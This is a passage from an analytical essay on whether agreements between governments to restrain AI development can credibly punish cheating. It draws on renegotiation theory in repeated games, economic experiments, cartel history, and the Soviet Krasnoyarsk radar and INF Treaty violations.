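The hard case is a pair of governments that disagree about the danger. In the earlier example, the relaxed government sees risks of 0.2 and 0.4, and the worried one sees 0.4 and 0.7. If the relaxed government cheats, the worried one needs a reward worth at least 2.5 per period. By its own estimates, racing alone is worth only 2.2. The only thing worth 2.5 to it is a return to mutual restraint, which is the forgiveness the relaxed government hopes for. So no agreement under which both sides always restrain can be weakly renegotiation-proof between these two, however patient they are.

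The two governments could sustain a lopsided agreement, for example one that lets the relaxed government race alone in about one period out of seven. The worried government's average payoff then falls to 2.2, so it no longer loses by racing alone while the relaxed government does penance. The relaxed government averages 2.6. Kivinen and Kuzmics found the same kind of compromise between the expert and the decision-maker. It is uncomfortable here because the government that is more afraid of AI has to accept more of the danger to make its threat to punish credible.

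Farrell and Maskin's proof of their test contained a mistake that was found almost thirty years later. It concerns agreements, like the lopsided one, whose payoffs the two sides can reach only by moving between several pairs of actions. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) gave a counterexample to a step that assumed independent random choices by each side could produce payoffs that in fact require a shared lottery. The published note of the same title (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) supplied a new proof with slightly more demanding conditions. In at least one of the two punishments, the injured side must now do better than under the agreement, not just equally well.

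Both results above still hold. In the running example, mutual restraint comes from a single pair of actions, so the result doesn't depend on the faulty step, and the punisher gets strictly more while punishing anyway (4 rather than 3). In the lopsided agreement, the relaxed government would get 3.2 while punishing the worried one, instead of its usual 2.6.

### Comparing an agreement with its rivals

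Weak renegotiation-proofness assumes that in talks after a breach, the two sides may switch to another part of the original plan but never consider a different plan. An agreement to race forever can therefore meet the standard.

Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stronger version. An agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for both sides than some other agreement that also passes. This assumes much more capable negotiators, who can find any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement at any time and move to it without cost or delay. Grim trigger had already failed the weak test, and a plan to race for ever now fails the strong one, because restraint backed by penance is better for both sides.

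In the running example, restraint backed by penance survives an offer to forgive. Throughout a penance, the average payoffs lie on a line. At one end the violator gets 0 and the injured side gets 4, and at the other each gets 3. No feasible combination is better for both sides than any point on that line, so they can't both gain by dropping the penance.

In some games, though, no agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof. This is true of the firms that compete on price once they are patient enough. Each weakly renegotiation-proof agreement contains some continuation that another such agreement beats, and that other agreement has the same weakness. Farrell and Maskin concede that their stronger version may be too demanding because it rules out an agreement for being worse than a rival, even when the rival isn't really credible itself.

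Bernheim and Ray's solution compares sets of continuations that pass the weak test. Such a set is "consistent" if, whenever a rival set beats some part of it, it also beats some part of the rival, either directly or through a chain of other sets. The two sides can then resist a tempting alternative because it would probably not last. A consistent set always exists, but it may look odd. In some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with moderately patient players, the only consistent behaviour is cyclical.

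Ray doubts that even the weak test is sound on its own terms. If two sides believe that tomorrow's play will come from a certain set of continuations, that belief may support an outcome today that both prefer to parts of the set. Both would then have reason to abandon those parts, even though every continuation in the set passed the test. None of this makes the threat of a mutual race more credible, because all these concepts start from the weak test, and in the running example a plan that combines restraint with a mutually harmful race fails it.

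### Might both sides accept a punishment that hurts both?

According to Kivinen and Kuzmics, economists disagree about how to strengthen the weak test but mostly agree that a credible agreement must at least pass it. That rather understates the dispute, because David Pearce dropped the requirement in 1987. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, Pearce argues that in a serious theory of renegotiation, what people expect after a breach and which statements they believe must depend on what has happened.

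If the two sides cancel a punishment because it hurts, they can hardly expect to carry out an equally painful one next time. Forgiveness makes sense only if a milder punishment would be enough in future. Under Pearce's test, an agreement therefore fails if, at some point in it, both sides would prefer even the harshest continuation of a self-enforcing alternative. Pearce later developed this approach with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti, focusing on agreements that treat the players alike.

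The running example shows how a mutual race can survive on this view when δ is 0.9 and agreements treat the two sides alike, having them race or restrain for whole periods at a time. Every such agreement has a low point, the continuation that is worst for both. The low point can't begin with restraint. If it did, a side could race alone for 4, face a continuation no worse than the low point, and race alone again. Repeating this would be worth at least 40, while permanent restraint is worth only 30. So the low point has to begin with both sides racing. The best thing that can follow is permanent restraint, so the low point is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

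An agreement that punishes each breach with one period of racing is worth exactly 28 at its low point. It also deters cheating, because the violator gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, which is worth 1.8 today. After a breach both sides would like to skip the race, but no arrangement of this kind would work with a gentler punishment. Grim trigger fails here too, since its low point is worth only 10. Pearce's approach therefore supports a threat of mutual racing as long as the race is no harsher than deterrence requires.

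Pearce's approach seems the right way to think about two governments that expect to need the agreement for a long time and know that one breach may not be the last. It is less persuasive as a description of how they would act just after a breach. Each would have to refuse a deal that benefits both immediately because of what accepting it would imply about some later crisis, and leaders may well convince themselves that the present case is exceptional. Penance avoids this difficulty because it gives the injured side an immediate reason to refuse. Pearce's approach therefore matters most if the violator will not submit to penance.

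The original agreement might also keep some force after the two sides have agreed to set it aside. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of this idea by Geir Asheim in which forgiveness is possible but dangerous. Suppose the punishment is a mutual race, and the two sides agree to call it off and return to restraint. One of them then races anyway and insists on going back to the original agreement. Under that agreement, both sides departed from the punishment at the same time, and joint departures are not punished. The side that pretended to forgive therefore goes unpunished for cheating. If both sides foresee this, neither accepts the offer, and the race goes ahead.

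### What happens if one side says no?

All the definitions so far leave out the negotiations. They compare payoffs and assume that the two sides will agree on whatever both prefer. Later economists modelled the talks directly, and in that approach, whether a mutual race survives as a punishment depends on what happens after one side refuses an offer.

Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, add a proposal stage to the repeated game. After both sides have acted in a period, one of them may get a chance to propose a new plan for the future, which takes effect if the other accepts. If the other refuses, the existing norm can penalise the proposer and reward the refuser. In their example, two coworkers, Ann and Bob, are stuck in a bad relationship worth 0.5 to each. Ann could propose a better one worth 1 to each. But if Bob gets 2 and Ann gets 0 when he refuses, he will refuse,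 so Ann will keep quiet.

The same mechanism can make a race survive an offer to forgive. Suppose a breach has led to a long race followed by restraint, worth an average of 1.2 per period to each side. The violator proposes returning to restraint now, which would give each side 3. Under the norm, the injured side refuses, and the two then enter a phase in which the violator mostly restrains and the injured side mostly races. Such a phase can give the injured side as much as 3⅔ on average while the violator gets 1, the least it can secure for itself. The injured side therefore gains by refusing, and the violator is better off not asking. The norm must also penalize the injured side if it is the one that offers to forgive.

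Safronov and Strulovici prove that, for patient players, an outcome can survive if it gives each side more than a certain floor, however often they can make proposals. A side's floor is its payoff when the other side does as well as possible, subject to the first side getting at least what it can secure on its own. In the running example that floor is 1, the payoff from permanent racing. So a mutual race can last long enough to wipe out nearly all the benefit of restraint, with both sides refusing to end it even though they can talk whenever they like.

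The more the two sides' interests conflict, the worse a punishment can be, because a side can be rewarded more for refusing an offer to forgive. With Gan's risks of 0.4 and 0.5, neither side gains by racing alone, and mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, so neither can do better by refusing it. If the sides can make proposals often enough, only restraint survives. The threat of a mutual race can therefore be credible in a prisoner's dilemma, where it is needed to deter a breach, but not when neither side would gain from a breach anyway.

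The theorem shows that such norms are possible, but not that two governments would adopt one. Both would have to understand that suggesting peace is an offence, even though they have just set up a dialogue and an incident channel so that either can suggest ways out of a crisis. The same economists reach a very different result when they change how talks work. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) summarises Safronov's newer model with Strulovici, in which the two sides agree on efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to negotiate, and negotiate as often as they can without removing the deterrent. A harmful punishment then lasts only as long as deterrence requires. Safronov adds that renegotiation makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, which needs no mutually harmful punishment.

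Refusal matters in another way in Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*. In every period of their model, the two sides first negotiate and can pay each other, and then act. If they fail to agree, neither pays, and they follow a fallback plan that may be bad for both and doesn't depend on who proposed what. In equilibrium, they always agree on the best joint plan available and divide the gain over the fallback according to their bargaining power. A mutual race can be the fallback, and although the two sides never carry it out, it affects the terms on which they settle.

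In the running example, with equal bargaining power and δ at 0.9, the threat of a mutual race does not deter cheating. Suppose that if talks fail after a breach, both sides race for one period and then return to restraint. That is worth 28 to each side, compared with 30 for an immediate return to restraint. Avoiding the race therefore gains them 4 in total, which they can split equally without any payment between them. The violator ends up with 31, the same as if it had been forgiven, so it gains by cheating.

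Suppose instead that in the fallback the violator restrains for a period while the injured side races. This is worth 27 to the violator and 31 to the injured side. They settle here too, but to divide the gain equally the violator pays the injured side 2, which leaves them with 28 and 32. The breach is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2 to the violator, less than the 30 from keeping the agreement. If talks did fail, the violator would still comply with the fallback, because defying it would bring 1 now and the same negotiation next period, for a total of 26.2, less than the 27 from complying. In this model, a race that hurts both sides equally gives the injured side nothing to bargain with. To deter a breach, the fallback would have to hurt the violator enough more than the injured side that the violator would pay to avoid it.

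## Do people and firms really bargain punishments away?

The theory of renegotiation assumes that two sides who can talk will drop a punishment that hurts both. Economists have tested this assumption on students playing games for money, and a few cartels have left records of how they treated members who cheated.

### A game that forgiveness should ruin

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, built a game in which, according to the theory, players who can renegotiate should never cooperate. Two players choose Low, Medium or High in each of two periods. These choices represent the prices of competing firms. In the first period, each player gets 60 points if both choose High. A player who agrees to High but then chooses Medium gets 114, and the partner loses 24.

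In the second period the payoffs change, and each player earns 30 points if both choose Low, 90 if both choose Medium and 120 if both choose High. In each case, neither player gains by switching alone. If both switch to Low after a breach, the cheat loses 90 points compared with High, which outweighs the 54 gained by cheating. If they switch to Medium instead, the cheat loses only 30, which is too little to deter cheating.

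The injured player also loses 90 points under Low, and no stable outcome in the second period would reward that player for punishing. Penance is therefore unavailable, and the only effective punishment resembles a two-sided race. A player who counts on forgiveness expects 234 points from cheating, compared with 180 from keeping the agreement.

Undergraduates played up to 20 rounds of this two-period game, with a new partner each time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86 percent of players chose Low in the first period. After that, most groups could communicate, but in different ways.

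One group could send only ready-made messages, including threats about the second period. Cooperation rose briefly and then collapsed. The threats did little good because 90 percent of the explicit ones named Medium.

Another group could chat freely before the first period. Cooperation in this group fell for several rounds but recovered, and 72 percent of players chose High in the final round. All the explicit threats in these chats were threats to choose Low, and receiving one reduced the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. Players who promised to be trustworthy also cheated less, but their promises had no measurable effect on their partners.

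The group that matters most for the theory could chat before the game and again after seeing the first-period choices. Cooperation was higher in this group than in any other and never declined, although under the theory it should have disappeared.

### Players forgave, but few took advantage

| | Chat before the game only | Chat again after the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Injured players who still chose High | 45% | 65% |
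| The same, from round 16 onward | 39% | 75% |
| Opening chats with an explicit threat of Low | 14% | 2% |
| Average gain from cheating, rounds 11–12 | 31 points | 10 points |
| Average gain from cheating, later | 12 points (rounds 19–20) | 35 points (rounds 15–16) |

As the theory predicted, players usually forgave cheating. When one player had cheated and the two could talk again, one of them proposed High, the forgiving choice, in 89 percent of the conversations, and 64 percent of those pairs then both chose it. If the alternative to Low, the punishment, is full forgiveness, cheating is unprofitable only when the cheat expects at least a 60 percent chance of Low. In the later rounds, only a quarter of injured players chose anything other than High, so cheating was profitable, yet most players didn't cheat.

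Cooper and Kühn think that players wanted to avoid being told off. Of the players whose partners had cheated them, 73 percent used the second chat to complain, often obscenely. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Vague threats made before the game reduced cheating among players who had a second chat but not among those who didn't, perhaps because players took the threats as warnings of a scolding.

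The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 players in the group, 56 were never reproached, and they broke only 2 percent of their agreements. But that figure was almost certain to be low, since players were reproached for breaking agreements. The other 20 broke 49 percent of their agreements overall, and 52 percent after their first reproach. So reproach may restrain people who are already inclined to keep their word, but it did not visibly reform the rest.

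The sums were also tiny. At 130 points to the dollar, a player could gain at most about 42 cents by cheating on an agreement to choose High. Even if the prospect of angry words deters people from cheating for 42 cents, it might not deter them from cheating for a lead in AI.

### Why another experiment found the opposite

Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, also used a two-stage game with non-binding messages. Some players could communicate only before the game, and others could also communicate between the stages. Messages before the game increased cooperation, but significantly less when players knew they could talk again between the stages, as renegotiation theory predicts.

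Cooper and Kühn attribute the difference to the kind of talk allowed. Andersson and Wengström's players had a limited set of messages, so when the chance to renegotiate weakened the threat of punishment, injured players could not berate cheats instead. Cooper and Kühn checked this by adding a second exchange of ready-made messages to their own game, and cooperation neither rose nor fell. That fits their explanation, but the test is weak because cooperation in the version with ready-made messages was collapsing anyway, so renegotiation could not have reduced it much further.

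More recent experiments use longer games in which players see each other's actions imperfectly, so a false alarm can suggest cheating when nobody has cheated. Dvorak and Fehrler found that under this noise, cooperation was stable only if players could communicate before every round. Communication made them more lenient and more forgiving, and they earned more. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that players sustained cooperation under noisy monitoring, and that they used more lenient strategies than under perfect monitoring.

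Forgiveness in these games stops a misreading from ending cooperation, a benefit the basic theory leaves out. Two governments relying on intelligence about each other's data centres would have the same reason to talk before punishing. But a government that has cheated can ask for the same leniency by claiming a misunderstanding.

### Cartels that could meet, and cartels that couldn't

If talking undermines punishment, penalizing talks should make punishment more credible. *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (McCutcheon 1997) draws this conclusion about price-fixing. Firms that risk a fine whenever they meet may still meet once to set up a lucrative cartel, but they may not risk another meeting just to cut short a price war after somebody cheats. A law against meetings can therefore make the cartel's threats more believable.

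The running example shows when this works. With δ at 0.9, agreeing to restraint raises each side's total from 10 to 30, a gain of 20. If the punishment for a breach is one period of racing, cancelling it gains each side only 2. So if each meeting reduces each side's total by more than 2 but less than 20, the two will meet to agree on restraint but not to forgive a breach. This doesn't work for a threat to race for ever. Cancelling that punishment gains each side 20, as much as the original agreement did, so a reduction large enough to prevent forgiveness would also have prevented the agreement.

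On McCutcheon's reasoning, the new dialogue and incident channel between China and the United States weaken deterrence, because they make the second meeting cheap.

The American sugar refiners of the late 1920s could also meet easily, since their cartel, the Sugar Institute, held weekly meetings. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied the detailed notes that an executive at one refiner took from January 1929 to mid-1930. Only about six of his colleagues read them, so he had little reason to be discreet.

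The Institute standardised business practices so that secret price cuts would be easier to spot. It did not set prices or output. At its meetings, refiners interpreted the rules, adapted them to new circumstances and explained actions that rivals might otherwise have mistaken for cheating. They also decided whether anyone had cheated. Some refiners did cheat, and the others retaliated only to a limited extent.

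This contradicts the simplest models of collusion, in which the threat of a return to full competition keeps anyone from cheating. But it doesn't show that the refiners bargained their punishments away, since retaliation would also be limited under Pearce's approach. Genesove and Mullin object that formal theory treats an agreement as complete, when real agreements leave gaps that the members must fill as they go. Much of what looks like renegotiation may be members deciding what the rules mean, which the parties to an AI agreement would also have to do often.

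Not every cartel threatened a general price war. Cooper and Kühn quote a document from a European case about wood pulp, in which the Finnish producers' sales company offered to respect a Spanish firm's dominance in Spain if that firm raised its prices elsewhere. If the Finns heard of low prices again, they would reconsider their sales in Spain. The threat targeted the Spanish firm's most important market, and carrying it out might have won the Finns some customers, so it was closer to penance than to a mutual race.

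*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews many empirical studies and concludes that many cartels survive. So a self-enforcing agreement can survive even if the parties are able to talk after a breach, though that ability may shorten the life of some agreements or limit how much they can achieve.

### A race played for points

These games and cartels concern prices, but an experiment published in July 2026 comes closer to the choice between restraint and racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told them they represented companies competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 players.

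In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

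The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The rules imply the following average payoffs over nine rounds if each player makes the same choice throughout:

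| Maximum risk | Races alone (T) | Both restrain (C) | Both race (R) | Restrains while the other races (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risks, racing throughout is much worse for both players than restraint, but a little cheating is still tempting. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one Unsafe move in a nine-round race against somebody who always plays Safe is worth about 99 points, because it wins the race and carries a 10 percent risk of losing the prize.

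After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but found none. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices.

The best predictor of a player's choice in their main analysis was the opponent's previous move. Among players who had played Safe in the previous round, as an injured side would have, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had played Unsafe than if the opponent had played Safe. That is enough to turn an even chance into 65 percent. In the preregistered analysis, which also allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical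 significance.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, rests on weaker evidence. It comes from exploratory analysis, and its statistical significance depends on whether the calculation includes players' first moves. Each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third when both players had just played Safe. The same estimates imply that position made almost no difference when the player had played Safe and the opponent Unsafe. In that case, players seem to have reacted more to the opponent's Unsafe move than to the size of the gap.

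This does not prove that a government would race after a breach. Racing back was in the injured player's interest at every risk level, since R is always above S in the table, though by only 1.4 points at the highest risk level. The experiment therefore did not test the game of chicken, in which the injured side does better by holding back. Each player's Unsafe moves also endangered only that player's own earnings, whereas a second national AI programme could add to a danger that both countries share. Finally, the players had made no agreement and had no chance to negotiate a return to Safe, so the results don't show whether they would have forgiven a breach.

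### How far students and refiners resemble governments

Cooper and Kühn are cautious about applying their results even to firms. The mix of honest players and cheats may differ among executives, whose profession selects for ambition. Executives may regard a broken promise much as poker players regard a bluff. They also decide in groups, and may care more about their colleagues' opinion than about a rival's. These cautions also apply to governments, perhaps more strongly.

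Two other differences affect forgiveness in opposite ways. The students met a new partner in every round, so a player who forgave did not have to worry that the same partner would cheat again. Governments do have to worry about this, which is Pearce's reason for refusing to cancel a punishment. But switching from High to Low cost an injured student about 69 cents, while a government that returns to racing may accept a higher chance of catastrophe. That makes forgiveness far more attractive than it was in the laboratory.

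The second difference probably matters more for a threat to race. Sugar refiners retaliated lightly even though they faced the same rivals every week, had strong reason to discourage the next breach, and stood to lose only profit.

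## What happened when the Soviet Union was caught breaking the ABM Treaty?

Governments have far more at stake in a punishment than students or sugar refiners do, and the American strategist Fred Iklé doubted that they would carry one out. In January 1961, when experts were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, he published an essay called "After Detection—What?" He argued that detection alone will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

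Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, reviews the reactions that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought that a democracy would need evidence strong enough to convince its public. Even then, its government might not want to endanger promising long-term policies to punish something already done. Economists formalised this temptation to forgive more than twenty years after Iklé described it.

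Iklé also distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative response brings back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. He thought this a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before if it gets caught: "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had never signed. But the injured side has to make what Iklé called a double sacrifice, by spending more on arms and risking a faster arms race.

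A threat to go back to racing is restorative in this sense. It works in the running example only because each side gets 3 from the agreement and 1 without it. If a violator no longer values the agreement, Iklé's objection applies in full.

Iklé later ran the US arms control agency. He was a senior Pentagon official in 1983, when American intelligence found a large Soviet radar where the ABM Treaty forbade it.

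### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. American supporters reasoned that if neither superpower could shield itself from retaliation, neither would have a reason to strike first. Each side could defend two sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each site.

A state could build interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly, but the large radars needed to guide them took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide from satellites. The negotiators therefore treated radar construction as an early sign of cheating. Article VI(b) required new radars for early warning of a missile attack to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be of little use for defending the interior.

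The fullest history of the episode is *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* by Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), who are sceptical of arms control generally. In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. Construction had probably started a year or two earlier. One of the radar's two main buildings eventually stood about 270 feet tall.

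Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Few people outside Moscow believed this, because a space-tracking radar points upward and this one faced the horizon. By 1986 the CIA had concluded that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. That December, Vitaly Katayev, an arms expert on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty (Katayev, 1986). No Soviet minister was as blunt about it for another three years.

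The Soviet Union seems to have broken the treaty to save money. A lawful site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost without proper road or rail links. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes two former Soviet negotiators who recalled that economics decided the matter and that nobody imagined such serious political trouble. According to Koch and colleagues, former officials say Moscow knew it was breaking the treaty and expected Washington to complain about a technicality.

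Some Pentagon officials suspected that the radar had a more serious purpose, which was to help guide interceptors in a nationwide defence. In a January 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation. A year later it dropped that qualifier, and by December 1985 it was warning that the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory.

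In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of Congress, scientists and journalists to the site, where they took over a thousand photographs (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). The visit did not settle whether the radar violated the treaty. The members of Congress thought it was poorly suited both to guiding interceptors and to tracking satellites. They expected it to become an early-warning radar, but argued that it was too far from completion to count as a violation yet. The administration held that construction itself broke the treaty, because the rule was meant to give years of notice.

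The following month Mikhail Gorbachev told the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling would do.

Moscow spent the next year seeking concessions in return for giving up the radar. It had already offered to halt work if the United States did the same at its own radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow said were also illegal. In November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers and the head of the KGB, signed a memorandum on what else to offer. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years (National Security Archive, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*). Gorbachev later proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. The first two offers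 would have required the United States to make concessions in exchange for compliance the treaty already required, and the third might have left much of the radar standing.

### What Washington could have done

The United States could respond by leaving the treaty, building forbidden defences of its own, ceasing to observe some other limit, or refusing to sign new agreements. Reagan's advisers argued about leaving the treaty at the White House on July 6, 1988, and the State Department's Office of the Historian has published the record as *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

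The formal question was whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would have entitled the United States to suspend or end the treaty. Most of the agencies thought the radar met the definition. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, partly because the Soviets had stopped building it.

Hardly anybody wanted to use the right that declaring a breach would give them. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, said no one was advising the president to abrogate any part of the treaty and that they were "kind of short on programmatic responses". John Whitehead of the State Department warned that the Soviets were better placed than the Americans to build a nationwide defence if the treaty collapsed. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted to declare a breach first and study the options afterwards. The exception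 was William Graham, the president's science adviser, who disliked the treaty and thought the prospect of unrestrained American technology would frighten Moscow into taking the radar down. He admitted this would need full funding, which Congress had been unwilling to provide.

Most of these advisers ranked S above R; that is, they preferred a treaty that the Soviet Union was breaking at one site to no treaty.

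Matching the violation was no easier. The United States did not want an illegal early-warning radar in Kansas. It had closed its only permitted missile-defence site in 1976, Congress having voted to shut it down the day after it became fully operational. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, suggested deploying the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Some officials did want the shield, but it was still a research programme.

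Reagan had already tried abandoning a different limit in May 1986, when he stopped observing SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear forces that the United States had been following voluntarily. He also sped up a cruise missile programme. But he promised not to deploy more long-range launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union, and much of the rest of his announcement was about continuing programmes he wanted anyway. Koch and colleagues found no military response designed specifically for Krasnoyarsk.

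The remaining way to punish the Soviet Union was to withhold new agreements. In March 1987 the Reagan administration had called compliance with old treaties an essential condition for new ones, but nine months later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while the radar was still standing. In August 1988 Reagan set a narrower condition, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 312*. The United States would not conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was to cut long-range nuclear weapons, or any agreement on defences and space weapons until the Soviets dismantled the radar. Reagan put off deciding whether to declare a material breach and told the Pentagon to have other responses ready by November.

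Three of Reagan's staff explained the reasoning in *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*. If the president declared a breach, reporters would ask what he meant to do about it, and "we currently have no response". Officials would end up listing all the things they were not going to do. The staff also recalled that earlier attempts to get the agencies to agree on responses had mostly failed. So after five years of denouncing the violation, the government still had to commission a study of how to punish it. Reagan never declared a breach. Two days before leaving office, he noted in his diary that there was no longer time.

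### Why did Moscow give way?

Gorbachev gave up the radar in September 1989, promising President George H. W. Bush in a letter to take it down without conditions. In October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, which was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been an open violation of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, but this was hard to believe because he had signed the 1987 memorandum. Demolition began the following spring. By early 1993 the taller building was down from 19 storeys to five, and Washington had agreed in principle to let Russia turn the remains into a furniture factory.

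The breach may have gone unpunished because both sides valued the treaty more than the punishment. The July 1988 minutes support this reading for the American side. On the Soviet side, ministers had in mind ten more years of the treaty in return for giving up the radar. Both governments also hoped to cut their offensive missiles. Limits on defences made this easier, as *Foundation for the Future*, which defended the treaty at the time, argued. A country can give up missiles more safely if it knows that the remaining ones will get through.

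The Soviet offer also suggests that Moscow feared an American withdrawal. That fear had more to do with Reagan's missile shield than with any threat to punish Moscow for the radar, but the radar made it worse. Even without a formal penalty, the violation was hurting Moscow. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that Krasnoyarsk had strengthened the case for the shield in Washington, and that Shevardnadze's confession took that argument away.

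On the other reading, refusing to conclude new agreements was the punishment, and it worked. Asia Times gives this account, in which Bush kept up his predecessor's pressure until Moscow conceded. The timing fits, since Gorbachev wanted START, and American and Soviet officials said in 1990 that the demolition was meant to clear the way for it (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*).

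But the threat never faced a hard test. START was not ready to sign in 1988 or 1989, so the United States gave up little by holding it back. By early 1990, after the Soviets had confessed, Bush had privately decided not to delay a finished treaty as long as the demolition was making reasonable progress. Gorbachev also had other reasons to give way, since he wanted to cut military spending and get more control over his generals. Koch and colleagues give most credit to steady pressure at the highest level, together with the promise of better relations, and they suspect that a different Soviet leader might have held out longer.

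I give more weight to the second reading than to the first, though the evidence doesn't let us separate the effect of American pressure from that of Gorbachev's own plans. I am more interested in why Washington kept to the condition for START after waiving it for the INF Treaty.

The United States probably refused START partly because the radar made the treaty itself less attractive. With fewer long-range missiles, it would have had more to fear from a nationwide Soviet defence. The INF Treaty, by contrast, removed a class of shorter-range missiles whose value depended much less on such a defence. The United States therefore had its own reason to refuse START and didn't need to hurt itself to punish the breach.

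Refusing to sign also left both countries where they already were, whereas leaving the ABM Treaty would have made both less secure. And Washington offered to forgive the breach only if the Soviet Union undid it. In the running example, a forgiven violator keeps what it gained.

None of this deterred the violation. Soviet planners had expected a mild reaction, and for several years they were roughly right. The Soviet Union eventually paid to build a giant radar at Krasnoyarsk that never operated and then paid to demolish it, but a government deciding whether to cheat in 1979 could not have predicted that. Of the four violators that Koch and colleagues studied, only the Soviet Union returned to compliance peacefully. The others were Germany after Versailles, Iraq and North Korea. Because they chose only cases of cheating, their sample can't show how often agreements hold. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring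 Arms Control Myths*, treats the belief that violators can be talked into complying as one of Washington's recurring mistakes.

### A treaty that the injured side left

The INF Treaty, which Reagan signed despite the radar, ended differently. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres.

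Washington first tried to persuade Moscow to comply with the INF Treaty, raising the matter in repeated meetings and calling sessions of the treaty's commission. From late 2017 it also imposed sanctions on Russian companies involved in the programme and began research on a comparable American missile. Russia went on to deploy the 9M729. In December 2018 the United States, with NATO's support, gave Russia sixty days to return to compliance. It gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Within weeks the United States had tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

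A Carnegie Endowment article (2014) argued against a tit-for-tat response and for better defences against cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would cancel whatever Russia had gained. It also recommended keeping New START, the later treaty on long-range weapons, because poor relations made those limits more valuable to the United States. Suspending the treaty to punish Russia would therefore have hurt the United States.

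The biggest difference from Krasnoyarsk was probably that many American officials wanted the United States to be free to build the missiles the INF Treaty banned, because China had never joined the treaty and had built up a large force of them. In 1988, almost none of Reagan's senior advisers wanted to be free of the ABM Treaty.

The violators also wanted different things. Krepon speculates that Russia's generals had always resented Gorbachev's concessions and wanted their missiles back. If so, the American withdrawal gave them what they wanted and let Russia share the blame. The withdrawal was the restorative response Iklé had described, with the weakness he had predicted. Gorbachev, by contrast, wanted both the ABM Treaty and START, so Washington had something to withhold.

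Waiting was also less risky in the 1980s. American officials thought in July 1988 that the radar was three to four years from working, whereas by 2019 Russia had deployed missiles.

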